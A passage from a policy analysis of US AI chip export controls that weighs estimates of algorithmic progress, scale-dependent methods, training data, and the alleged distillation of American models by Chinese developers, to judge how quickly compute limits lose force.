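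Analysts outside the chip industry have made similar arguments. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) suggests that the controls may be accelerating China's progress, because its engineers are learning to use limited compute more efficiently. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) finds that Chinese policymakers have good reason to build a fully self-reliant chip industry. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* reports that the gap between the two countries' best models shrank from an estimated 12 to 14 months to about 2 or 3 months while Washington was tightening the controls.

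According to this argument, a shortage of compute may lead a developer to find better methods, which speeds up its algorithmic progress. Separately, a protected market may help local companies make better chips, which narrows the compute gap.

Amodei disputes the first mechanism. He attributes DeepSeek's innovations mainly to talented engineers with plenty of chips, not to the controls. He expects American companies to adopt the same methods and run them on more hardware. If he is right, a chip shortage closes the gap only if the restricted developer keeps its discoveries secret or finds methods that work especially well on inferior chips. According to McGuire, DeepSeek has repeatedly named access to compute as its biggest constraint.

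McGuire answers the second mechanism by arguing that Huawei lacks production capacity, not customers. It already can't make enough chips for the Chinese market, because separate controls keep the best chipmaking machines from SMIC, its main manufacturer in China, and more demand doesn't solve that problem. Many of Huawei's existing chips use silicon dies made outside China. Heim reports that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, produced about 3 million of these dies after an order from a Chinese intermediary, in breach of the controls. Nvidia's falling market share is what one would expect from a ban on selling its best products, whether or not Chinese chips improved.

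These replies are strongest for the next few years. CSIS notes that SMIC surprised experts in 2022 by making 7-nanometre chips with older machines, and that Huawei was reportedly testing its own version of the most advanced chipmaking machines. A guaranteed market could pay for a decade of such work even if it adds few chips now. But China might have protected its chipmakers anyway. Beijing has at times blocked imports of Nvidia's H20. McGuire interprets this as a bargaining tactic, though it also reserves customers for Huawei.

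The Asia Society's figures show the gap shrinking, whereas Amodei expected it to grow as reasoning models became expensive to train. The figures don't establish that the controls caused the gap to shrink. Faster algorithmic progress could have narrowed it on its own, and Chinese developers may also have benefited from distillation or from chips they bought before the rules tightened.

Huang's position has moved closer to his opponents'. He still wants the world's AI to run on American technology, but he told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3 that America should always get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country (Huang 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). In practice, that would leave China about one generation behind.

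### Four disputed facts

The three positions differ on four factual questions. Their supporters don't answer all four directly, so some entries in this table are inferences from their wider arguments.

| Question | Limits expire quickly | A compute advantage lasts | Denial defeats itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| How fast does the compute needed for a capability fall? | At least threefold a year, perhaps far more | About fourfold a year, while leaders' compute grows as quickly | Fastest where chips are scarce |
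| Who can use better methods? | Nearly everyone, including developers below the threshold | Everyone, but those with the most chips gain the most | Restricted developers especially, since they design for weak chips |
| What do slower links cost? | Little, and less as distributed training improves | More as training runs grow | Little once engineers have adapted |
| What can developers achieve on restricted hardware? | Dangerous or near-frontier models | A few good models, some months late | A shrinking lag, then leading models on Chinese chips |

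The rate of algorithmic progress matters most to anyone relying on a fixed limit. For a tenfold gap, going from the low end of Barnett's range to the high end cuts the erosion time by almost three-quarters. If the leader's compute grows 4.2-fold a year, the same change cuts the follower's lag by only about half, from 11 months to 5.

The evidence on the use of better methods could favour either side. A scale-dependent improvement, whose benefit grows with training compute, would help leaders more than followers and support Amodei's view. Distillation would help followers more.

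Heim counts Nvidia's networking technology among the advantages that Chinese suppliers can't yet match. But CSIS reports that Chinese developers are already training models across separate data centres, which would be impractical if slow connections greatly hindered training.

DeepSeek's early models can't settle the question about hardware. The chips SemiAnalysis attributed to the company included H800s, which match the H100's arithmetic speed, and H100s that Amodei thinks were smuggled. Models trained entirely on Chinese chips, or on chips a full generation old, would be a much better test.

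## How fast the compute needed for a given capability falls

Published estimates of algorithmic progress range from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, including their error margins, according to Epoch AI's 2026 review of the field. A capability that first takes ten times the permitted compute would fit under the limit after 24 years at the lowest rate and after five months at the highest. Most central estimates fall between 3-fold and 20-fold a year, but they don't all measure the same thing.

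### Two ways to measure progress

Both of the usual methods start from a list of released models and require each model's release date, training compute and capability.

The simpler method tracks the least training compute used to reach each level of capability. A researcher picks a benchmark score, goes through the models that reach it in order of release, and keeps each one that took less training compute than all the earlier ones. The researcher then plots the compute of the models kept against time, with compute on a logarithmic scale, and fits a straight line whose slope gives the rate. If the line falls by a factor of ten in a year, a is 10.

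Few models set records, so one unusual pair can badly distort the estimate. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If the compute needed fell fivefold every month, it would fall by a factor of about 244 million (5^12) in a year, and nobody thinks methods improve that quickly. The gap arose because two companies with different methods happened to release models in the same summer.

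The second method fits an equation to many models at once. A 2025 study by Epoch AI researchers used

C = k × log10(F) + b

where C is a model's capability score, F is its training compute, k is the number of points that a tenfold increase in compute adds, and b stands for the quality of the methods and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, that is worth as much as multiplying compute by 10^(Δb/k), so

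a = 10^(Δb/k)

The estimate of a is very sensitive to k. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, cites a trend of 16.6 points a year for the best models on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which merges many benchmarks into one scale. Suppose the leaders' compute quadruples each year. If a tenfold increase in compute is worth 15 points, compute growth explains 9 of the 16.6 points, and a is 3.2. If it is worth 10 points, compute growth explains only 6, and a is 11. A modest disagreement about k is therefore enough to account for the difference between the two values in the earlier toy example.

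Estimating k requires models that differ in compute but share the same methods, and such families are scarce. The 2025 study used 12 models from three generations of Meta's Llama. Its main estimate was a 6-fold fall in required compute per year, with intervals from 2 to 50 depending on the family. An ordinary regression across models gave 20-fold, and tracking the models that used the least compute gave about 10-fold, with individual results from 2 to 400.

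Both methods depend on compute figures that most leading companies keep secret. They also need a benchmark that stays useful for years, but models tend to max out benchmarks faster than that.

### The eight-month halving

In the best-known estimate, from 2024, Epoch AI fitted statistical models to the pretraining loss of 231 language models going back to 2012. It found that the compute needed to reach a given loss had halved about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. The yearly reduction factor, *a*, is therefore about 2.8, with an interval of 1.8 to 5.3. Scharre's halving time of 8.4 months and the threefold yearly reduction that Scher and Thiergart assumed are both close to this estimate.

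The progress was uneven. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, was worth almost two years of average progress. Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data, was worth another 8 to 16 months.

Epoch AI's researchers also tried dozens of other equations, which gave a wide range of rates. Developers added compute and improved their methods over the same years, so it is hard to tell from the data how much each contributed to progress. When the researchers reran the analysis on newer data, the central figure stayed at about threefold a year, but the interval widened to between 1.5-fold and 64-fold.

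The study covers only pretraining and includes no models from the period when developers began putting much of their effort into reinforcement learning. It describes the years up to 2023 reasonably well, but applying it to 2026 requires assuming that nothing important has changed since then.

### The cheapest models since 2023

In a late 2025 estimate for MIRI, Aaron Scher applied the first method to newer models and included the effects of training after pretraining. Scher took compute figures from Epoch AI's database and capability scores from the company Artificial Analysis, whose Intelligence Index averaged ten benchmarks. The table gives the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach each score, along with the lowest and highest rates found by removing one record-setting model at a time.

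| Index score | Record-setting models | Fall per year | Range after deleting one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 16× | 9× to 22× |
| 10 | 3 | 70× | 1.2× to 10 million× |
| 15 | 6 | 11× | 8× to 13× |
| 20 | 8 | 9× | 8× to 33× |
| 25 | 7 | 210× | 50× to 320× |
| 30 | 5 | 17× | 14× to 26× |
| 35 | 5 | 26× | 21× to 9,500× |
| 40 | 6 | 17× | 9× to 17,000× |
| 45 | 6 | 30,000× | 3,300× to 210,000× |

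The median fall in required compute across all the capability levels Scher measured, including three higher ones with only two record-setters each, is 16-fold a year. An average of the logarithms that excludes those three levels and gives more weight to levels with better data corresponds to 57-fold a year. This figure is rounded to "60×" in the post's title.

That second figure depends heavily on the bottom row. The trend at a score of 45 covers less than seven months and starts with Grok 3, which xAI trained with an enormous amount of compute. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with far less. Without that level, the weighted average falls from 57 to about 25.

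A critic in the comments argued that Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B accounted for the whole result, since both companies had used large amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Scher reran the numbers without either model. The weighted average fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The critic then withdrew the claim. In eight of the nine rows above, no single deletion lowers the rate below about 8.

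Other objections remained. A method that gives 9-fold at one score and 30,000-fold at another isn't measuring any single quantity well. Later models may also have been trained more for the benchmarks, or on data that included the answers. Many of them also reason at length before answering, so they need less training compute partly because they use more compute each time someone runs them. The critic still agreed that threefold a year is too low for this kind of progress.

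One comparison in Scher's post avoids several of these problems because both models come from the same company. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about 7.5 months after its Qwen2.5-72B, used about a tenth of the training compute and did better on the benchmarks. That reduction is equivalent to 40-fold a year. Part of the improvement comes from reasoning at length, but the two base models were also close in ability before any training to reason that way. This is only one pair, and Scher chose it because both models were unusually efficient for their time.

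Scher distinguishes *catch-up* progress, which is how quickly the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability falls, from *frontier* progress, which is how much new methods improve the best models. Catch-up can be faster because later developers know the goal is reachable and can use distillation. Erosion time depends on the catch-up rate. The follower's lag also depends on the frontier rate, which determines how long ago the leader had the follower's current capabilities. The frontier rate is harder to measure because nobody trains a giant model with old methods to see how good it would have been.

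Scher and the critic argued at length about method but made similar, checkable forecasts. In September 2025, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 65.9 on the index after about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP of training. The critic predicted that by September 29, 2026, the least training compute needed to score 65 would fall about 13-fold, to 3 × 10^23 FLOP, with an 80% range from 6 × 10^22 to 10^24. Scher predicted a fall of about 20-fold, to 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, with an 80% range from 1.9 × 10^22 to 1.9 × 10^24.

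The date has now passed. Scoring the forecasts requires a sound compute estimate for the model that reached that level with the least compute, and an index whose scores still mean the same thing. Scher expected Artificial Analysis to keep changing the mix of tests. If it did, a score of 65 in September 2026 represents a different level of capability from the one either forecaster had in mind.

### Falling prices

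Prices offer a rough check because companies publish them, unlike training compute. Scher calculated that the price per million tokens for a given score on the same index fell about 82-fold a year. OpenAI has suggested 40-fold as a reasonable figure for recent years.

These numbers overstate progress. Newer models often generate far more tokens to answer the same question, so the price per token falls faster than the price per answer. In 2025, Gundlach and colleagues corrected for this by measuring the cost of running a whole benchmark, and found that the price of a given performance fell 5- to 10-fold a year. Prices also fall when hardware gets cheaper or competition lowers profit margins. When they restricted the data to open models, where margins matter less, and removed the decline in hardware prices, the remaining decline was about threefold a year.

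Even the corrected figure measures the cost of running models, not training them. The two costs usually fall together, since a smaller model is cheaper both to train and to run. But a developer can also train a small model for much longer than usual to make it cheap to run, which lowers the price without reducing training compute. The threefold result is therefore only weak evidence against the highest estimates for training.

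### What the estimates have in common

Parker Whitfill, who co-wrote *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, raised what may be the most damaging objection to the statistical approach. The 2024 study assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time, which is plainly false. If the developers with the most compute also have the best methods, the equation attributes the effects of both to compute, so its estimate of k is too high and its estimate of a is too low. If developers with less compute have the best methods, the errors are reversed.

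Whitfill estimates that the true growth rate could be as little as one-ninth of what Epoch AI's study found. If that refers to the exponential growth rate, a threefold yearly gain would shrink to about 1.13-fold. Epoch AI itself calls the rebuttal potentially "quite a devastating" one.

A rate near 1.1 is still hard to reconcile with direct comparisons. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020, but it does far better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI's review estimates the gain at 2- to 5-fold a year. The Qwen pair is stronger evidence against such a low rate, because differences between companies can't explain the improvement.

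| Estimate | Method | Central rate per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Statistical fit, pretraining only | 3× | 1.5× to 64× (updated) |
| Epoch AI researchers, 2025 | Statistical fit, k from model families | 6× | 2× to 50× |
| Same study | Ordinary regression | 20× | 7× to 40× |
| Same study | Cheapest models | 10× | 2× to 400× |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | Statistical fit | 3× | 2× to 40× |
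| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | Small training experiments, extrapolated to 10^23 FLOP | 2.2× | not given |
| MIRI, 2025 | Cheapest models; central rate is Scher's overall judgement | 20× | 2× to 200× |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2025 | Prices, adjusted | 3× | not given |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Judgement from the literature | 10× | 2× to 50× |

None of these fully covers post-training, the stage after pretraining that includes reinforcement learning, because there is too little public data on how much compute developers use for it. Epoch AI's review cites estimated gains of 5- to 30-fold from individual post-training techniques, and roughly 10-fold from the first reasoning models on hard science and mathematics questions. But these are one-time gains, and nobody knows how many to expect in a year.

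Epoch AI's best guess is that the compute needed for a given capability falls 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, including an allowance for post-training. The review describes this as a subjective estimate that its author might change from one day to the next. It also notes that the figure looks odd over a longer period. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 are almost six years apart, so tenfold annual progress would make the newer methods about a million times as efficient, though the two designs are not that different. Better training data probably explains much of the gap, along with methods whose benefit grows with scale.

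### OpenAI's loss curve

Most of this work uses models released before the end of 2025. In November 2026, OpenAI published a different kind of evidence. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), gives the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Pachocki concedes that this gives competitors a clearer view of where OpenAI stands.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to calculate a model's loss. The tester shows the model text it has never seen, records the probability the model gave to each actual next token, takes the negative natural logarithm of each, and averages the results. OpenAI uses its own code as the test text. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking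 mathematics. At these losses, GPT-4 typically gave the right token a probability of about 40%, and the model at 0.76 gave it about 47%.

Pretraining loss barely fell for years, then began falling much faster in early 2026. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, which is almost three years older. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post for the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to data on 13 models. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that other ways of drawing the lines give ratios from about 4 to 10.

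It would be a mistake to conclude that a rose sevenfold. Over a short stretch of the curve,

yearly fall in loss = m × (log10 s + log10 a)

where m is the fall in loss from a tenfold increase in effective compute and s is the yearly growth in training compute. OpenAI has published the left side of this equation and none of the three quantities on the right. Raschka wished for the same chart with training FLOP along the bottom, which would supply s.

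Suppose, for illustration, that m is 0.1. A fall of 0.156 then means that effective compute for pretraining grew 36-fold in a year. If OpenAI quadrupled its training compute, better methods contributed a factor of 9. If it used 12 times as much compute, methods contributed a factor of 3, and if it used 36 times as much, methods contributed nothing. The earlier period is also odd, because a fall of 0.022 means that effective compute grew only 1.7-fold a year, less than training compute alone grew at most leading developers.

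That oddity fits what gw (2026), a pseudonymous commenter on the forum LessWrong, considers the leading explanation in *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. When it fixed the problem in early 2026, it could use a backlog of research and a much larger stock of chips at the same time. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described the resulting model, which came out around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together. If this explanation is right, the slow years and the fast months belong to one trend that OpenAI's difficulties had held back, and an average over the whole period would be a better guide to a than either line.

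Some of the bend may be a measurement artefact. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, and the published figures may not correct for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so an uncorrected change would hide improvement in those years. That would make the early line too flat and the ratio of 7 too high, but it wouldn't produce the drop in 2026. OpenAI also concedes that its test set is small.

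The philosopher Toby Ord also worries that newer models train on more code, which gives them an advantage on a test made of code. Ivanov measured open models on code, web text and other material and found that the choice of material made little difference. This result makes Ord's explanation less likely, though open models may not behave like OpenAI's.

### What loss leaves out

Loss also doesn't capture gains made after pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Reinforcement learning accounts for much of the difference. The May 2025 post *What's going on with AI progress and trends* guessed that progress measured by loss alone was somewhat below threefold a year, partly because developers had shifted their effort elsewhere. The flat stretch in OpenAI's curve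 is consistent with that.

Using 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, Ivanov estimated that ECI scores rise by 6.9 points a year when loss stays the same. That is about half the 13.3 points a year by which the best open models improved, so around half of open models' progress in this period was not reflected in lower loss.

The reverse also seems to happen. The trend in OpenAI's loss turned sharply downward in 2026, but neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index shows a matching break. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes how METR builds that index. According to Techkoll, some of the same researchers suggested on December 5 that models also differ in how well they use long answers. A model that reasons efficiently over many tokens can score well even with a mediocre base model. Gains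 in reasoning could therefore have raised the indexes while loss stood still, and slower gains in reasoning could have masked the later drop in loss. METR presents this as a possibility it hasn't yet tested thoroughly.

Thresholds are meant to track what models can do, so the lack of a break in the capability indexes matters more than the bend in the loss when estimating a. So far, OpenAI's curve is good evidence that pretraining is improving again, but weak evidence that the compute needed for a given capability is falling several times faster than before.

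### Anthropic's acceleration

On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, answered OpenAI by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). According to METR, as summarised by Techkoll, Anthropic's loss has also fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was flat. This supports gw's view that the bend in OpenAI's curve has a lot to do with OpenAI itself. The two companies' loss levels can't be compared directly because they test on different text.

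METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides stronger evidence of a general speed-up. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, compute and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of the assessment on trust.

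Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a main estimate that Anthropic's models are improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate, as measured by Anthropic's version of the ECI, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on choices in the analysis, and it falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included.

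Unlike OpenAI's loss curve, this assessment covers training compute. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. If s stayed the same, a must have risen. In the capability equation, the rate of improvement is proportional to the logarithm of s × a, so improving 1.9 times as fast means raising s × a to the power of 1.9. With s at 4, an earlier a of 3 would become 28, or 8 at the lower estimate of 1.4.

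If a is 10, the result is 44 at the lower estimate and nearly 280 at the higher one. The higher result is hard to believe. Either methods were improving more slowly before the acceleration than an a of 10 implies, or points on the index don't correspond to equal multiples of compute, which would invalidate the calculation.

METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance with research, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist suggests more simply that Anthropic may have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI. The blogger observes that OpenAI's progress on the ECI roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Nobody credited AI assistance then, because coding agents weren't good enough.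 Anthropic's progress didn't speed up until late 2025, when it did so by about the same factor.

These accounts lead to different forecasts. If AI does the extra research, better models should keep raising a, and any fixed value will soon be out of date. If reinforcement learning arrived at two companies at different times, each had a single speed-up and the industry isn't accelerating again. The figure of 1.4 for all developers is lower than METR's estimate for Anthropic alone, as one would expect if much of Anthropic's change was catching up. METR suggested another possible explanation for the gap, that Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its rivals do.

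### Low, middle and high values

A low value of 3 agrees with the pretraining studies, the adjusted prices and *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. The true value could be nearer 2, given Whitfill's objection and the small-scale experiments. But the estimate of 3 leaves out most post-training, and most evidence from models released since 2023 suggests a higher value.

The middle value is Epoch AI's estimate of 10. MIRI's median of 16 is higher, but benchmark practice and longer reasoning probably inflate it. The high value is 50, which is the top of Epoch AI's interval and a little below MIRI's weighted average. The evidence from 2026 isn't firm enough to change the middle value, but it makes that value more likely to be too low than too high, because nearly all the estimates use models from before the acceleration that METR found.

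| | a | Compute needed halves every | Tenfold gap erodes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3 | 7.6 months | 25 months |
| Middle | 10 | 3.6 months | 12 months |
| High | 50 | 2.1 months | 7 months |

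## Who can use the gains: scale, data and copying

In the lag formula, the restricted developer makes algorithmic progress at the same rate as the leader but learns new methods after a delay. The formula overestimates the restricted developer's progress if the most valuable methods help only in very large training runs, and underestimates it if the developer can skip the methods and copy what the leader's finished model does.

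### Methods that need scale

Plot a method's loss against training compute, with both axes on logarithmic scales, after subtracting the part of the loss that no method can remove. The result is roughly a straight line sloping down. When a new method's line runs parallel to the old one's, the new method saves the same factor of compute in every training run, large or small. When the new line is steeper, the lines spread apart and the saving grows with the size of the run. If the slopes are α for the old method and β for the new one, then

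saving at compute C = k × C^(β/α − 1)

where k is a constant. With equal slopes the exponent is zero and the saving never changes.

Epoch AI's 2024 study implied that training methods became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a team at MIT looked for the source of those gains by training small models, changing one component at a time (such as the optimizer or the way the model tracks word order), and measuring the compute each version needed to reach the same loss. Most changes cut the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. All the tested changes together, including the switch from the LSTM (an older design that reads text one token at a time) to the Transformer, cut it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate savings gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

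The team then trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes, up to about 29 million parameters. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy loss target, and 29 times less to reach a harder one. The scaling curves for an early Transformer and a modern one were almost parallel, so the many small refinements since 2017 seem to help equally at every size. The team calculated that Chinchilla scaling helps more in larger runs.

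Extending these lines to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the team's figure for a 2023 training budget, gives a total efficiency gain of about 3,360-fold. The Transformer contributes a factor of 352, Chinchilla scaling 3.7 and everything else about 2.6. On a logarithmic scale, the first two, which depend on scale, account for 88% of the reconstructed gain. A developer limited to 10^16 FLOP would have gained only about 20-fold from better algorithms over the decade, less than it gained from better chips.

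The factor of 352 is an extrapolation over several orders of magnitude, and the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP is almost four orders of magnitude beyond that. A small error in the slope of the LSTM line would change the result a lot, and researchers have done little work on tuning large LSTMs. The two changes still account for most of the gain when the team varies the difference in slopes by 25%. But the team didn't test better datasets or cover anything introduced after 2023, including reinforcement learning for reasoning.

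The 88% could be too low. The team counts mixture-of-experts, a design that sends each token through only a few of a model's sub-networks, as a fixed twofold saving. In *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, cites two papers that put the saving at 7-fold and 20-fold and find that it grows with compute.

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, found a similar division when they trained small GPT-style models at two sizes. The methods they expected to work at any scale together reduced the compute needed by up to 3.5-fold. Those they expected to need scale made the smaller model worse and made little difference to the larger one. For the Transformer, they relied on the 2017 paper that introduced it, in which the design beat earlier translation systems with 20 to 50 times less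 compute. They concluded that limits on hardware would slow progress but couldn't stop it, because some methods help everyone.

### How much scale-dependence costs a follower

The MIT figures imply that the combined advantage of the Transformer and Chinchilla scaling roughly doubles with each tenfold increase in compute. If every new method behaved this way, which is probably too pessimistic, and a were 10 at the leader's scale, a follower with a third of the leader's compute would get an a of about 7. With the leader's training compute growing fourfold a year, this would lengthen the follower's lag from 3.6 months to 3.9, or by about ten days.

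For a developer held to a fixed limit of a tenth of the compute that a capability first needed, a is about 5, so the gap takes 17 months to erode instead of 12. Forethought finds a larger difference using figures from an earlier draft of the MIT study. Between 2017 and 2025, the compute needed for a given loss halved about every 7 months for developers who kept scaling up, but only about every 13 months for one held at 10^18 FLOP. A tenfold gap would erode in 23 months at the faster rate and 43 at the slower one.

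Published rates overstate a follower's progress by an amount that depends on how people measure them. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, asks whether AI could improve itself rapidly without more chips, but his arithmetic also applies to a developer who can't get more chips. In his invented example, a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP one year and 3 × 10^25 the next. Matching the newer model with the older methods would take 10^26 FLOP, so the company records a gain of about 3.3-fold. On the old budget, the new methods would have given a 2.5-fold gain. The error is modest because compute only tripled between the two measurements.

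The problem becomes large when someone compares current models with a very old method. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) describes an extreme hypothetical case in which developers adopted the Transformer in 2018 and then changed only the size of their models. The Transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM would still look like steady algorithmic progress. MIRI's method of tracking the models that used the least compute largely avoids this problem, since those models mostly come from small training runs.

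The same post describes another kind of progress that followers may not be able to use. Engineers spend much of their time fitting training software to particular hardware, for example by making lower-precision arithmetic work on a new chip. A company may count the result as a better method, but a developer without that chip gains nothing from it.

### Better data

Some of what these studies call algorithmic progress is better training data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* and Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) both raise the possibility that most of it is better data. However, Millidge also saw signs that new model designs and optimizers were starting to matter more.

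Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports the most direct test. Dwarkesh Patel and his co-author Han took one published model recipe and one public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on the combinations, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At a budget of 10^19 FLOP, replacing the 2019 dataset with the 2025 one cut the compute needed 12-fold, while replacing the 2019 recipe with the 2025 one cut it 3.7-fold. The two savings were mostly independent.

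A rougher comparison supports the same conclusion. A program called nanochat trains a model as good as GPT-2 for $73, while the original cost OpenAI about $43,000 in 2019. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* gives a guess at the breakdown of this 600-fold fall: 8-fold from data, 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning methods and 2.5-fold from tuning the software to the hardware.

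Both comparisons involve tiny models, and data quality may matter less in large ones. A small model has limited capacity, so its training data needs to be chosen carefully. A large model can absorb mediocre text without much harm, and strict filtering leaves too little text to train it on. Forethought cites a paper in which filtering helps at low compute but does harm once the training run is large enough. If that holds generally, filtering, unlike the Transformer, most benefits developers with little compute.

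These datasets are also public, so a restricted developer can download the 2025 collection and get the 12-fold saving almost as soon as a leader does. Testing datasets on small models takes little compute.

AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on data that they commission from human experts and don't publish. Patel (2026), in *The sample efficiency black hole*, doubts that models have become much better at learning from a given amount of data, and thinks developers have mostly given them more and better data. If that's right, a follower with good methods and plenty of chips would still lack the private data, though it could get some of the benefit by questioning a model that had been trained on it.

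### Copying the leader's model

To distil a rival's model, a developer sends it many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Answers that include the rival model's reasoning are especially useful. The follower saves compute because the leader has already found good answers. A model in reinforcement learning may fail many times for each success, but the follower can train on successful answers from the start. The compute the leader used on failed attempts is not counted in the follower's training compute.

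The follower can only copy an existing model that it can query, so it stays behind by at least the time it takes to collect that model's answers and train on them. It has nothing new to copy if the leader stops developing models or keeps its best one private. Within those limits, its shortage of compute matters much less than it does in the lag formula.

On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to the agencies, these companies have extracted billions of tokens from American models since late 2024, often through resellers that hide who is asking. The agencies describe distillation as the core of the companies'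 strategy, "not merely a supplement", and believe it has made their models much quicker and cheaper to develop. They advise American companies to look for suspicious accounts and subtly alter the answers those accounts receive.

The next day, a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusation groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run *Global Times*. The ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. The dispute had been building since April, when the US government called industrial-scale distillation unacceptable. Caixin's *美国情报机构及FBI称中国6家AI公司蒸馏* (2026) notes that the technical community still disagrees about the practice.

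The two governments mainly disagree about whether distillation is legitimate. That question doesn't affect the length of the lag, which depends partly on how much of China's progress distillation explains. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs Bite* (2026) suggests that the spread of distillation could weaken American limits on chip sales, because it lets Chinese developers build on their rivals' capabilities. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, call distillation's influence "plausibly significant" and list it beside smuggled chips, espionage, returning researchers and the use of American models as research tools.

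The advisory doesn't settle the matter, because most of the dozen American models it alleges DeepSeek used to train V3 and R1 came out after DeepSeek had first released both. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out after the alleged copying for V3 and R1 ended in mid-2025. The versions that drew so much attention in January 2025 could not have drawn on those newer models, though later updates could have used some of them.

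A few billion tokens is also a small amount of data by the standards of pretraining. Llama-3 8B was trained on 15 trillion, thousands of times more. Well-chosen answers are far more useful per token than ordinary web pages, particularly for teaching a model to reason or write software. They probably can't replace pretraining, so a follower still needs a strong base model of its own.

### Inventing methods with few chips

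A restricted developer can also invent methods if it has enough compute for the experiments. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he used the original paper to estimate how many operations the experiments took and how fast the hardware was. He then asked how many of them would have been possible under a cap.

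About half of the 36 innovations would still have been possible under a cap equal to the training compute of GPT-2, a 2019 model, and about half under a cap of eight H100s. Nine needed almost no training compute because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation, although testing some of them took many chips. Barnett concluded that export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries.

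His figures cover only the experiments that the papers reported. They leave out failed attempts, later tests at larger scale, post-training, and anything that closed companies such as OpenAI have invented but not published. On the other hand, researchers working under a cap would have used compute more sparingly.

The count also treats every innovation as equal, though half of them may have produced much more or much less than half of the gain. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a member of Sanderson's team draws nearly the opposite lesson from history, that the largest advances took a lot of compute to develop and validate.

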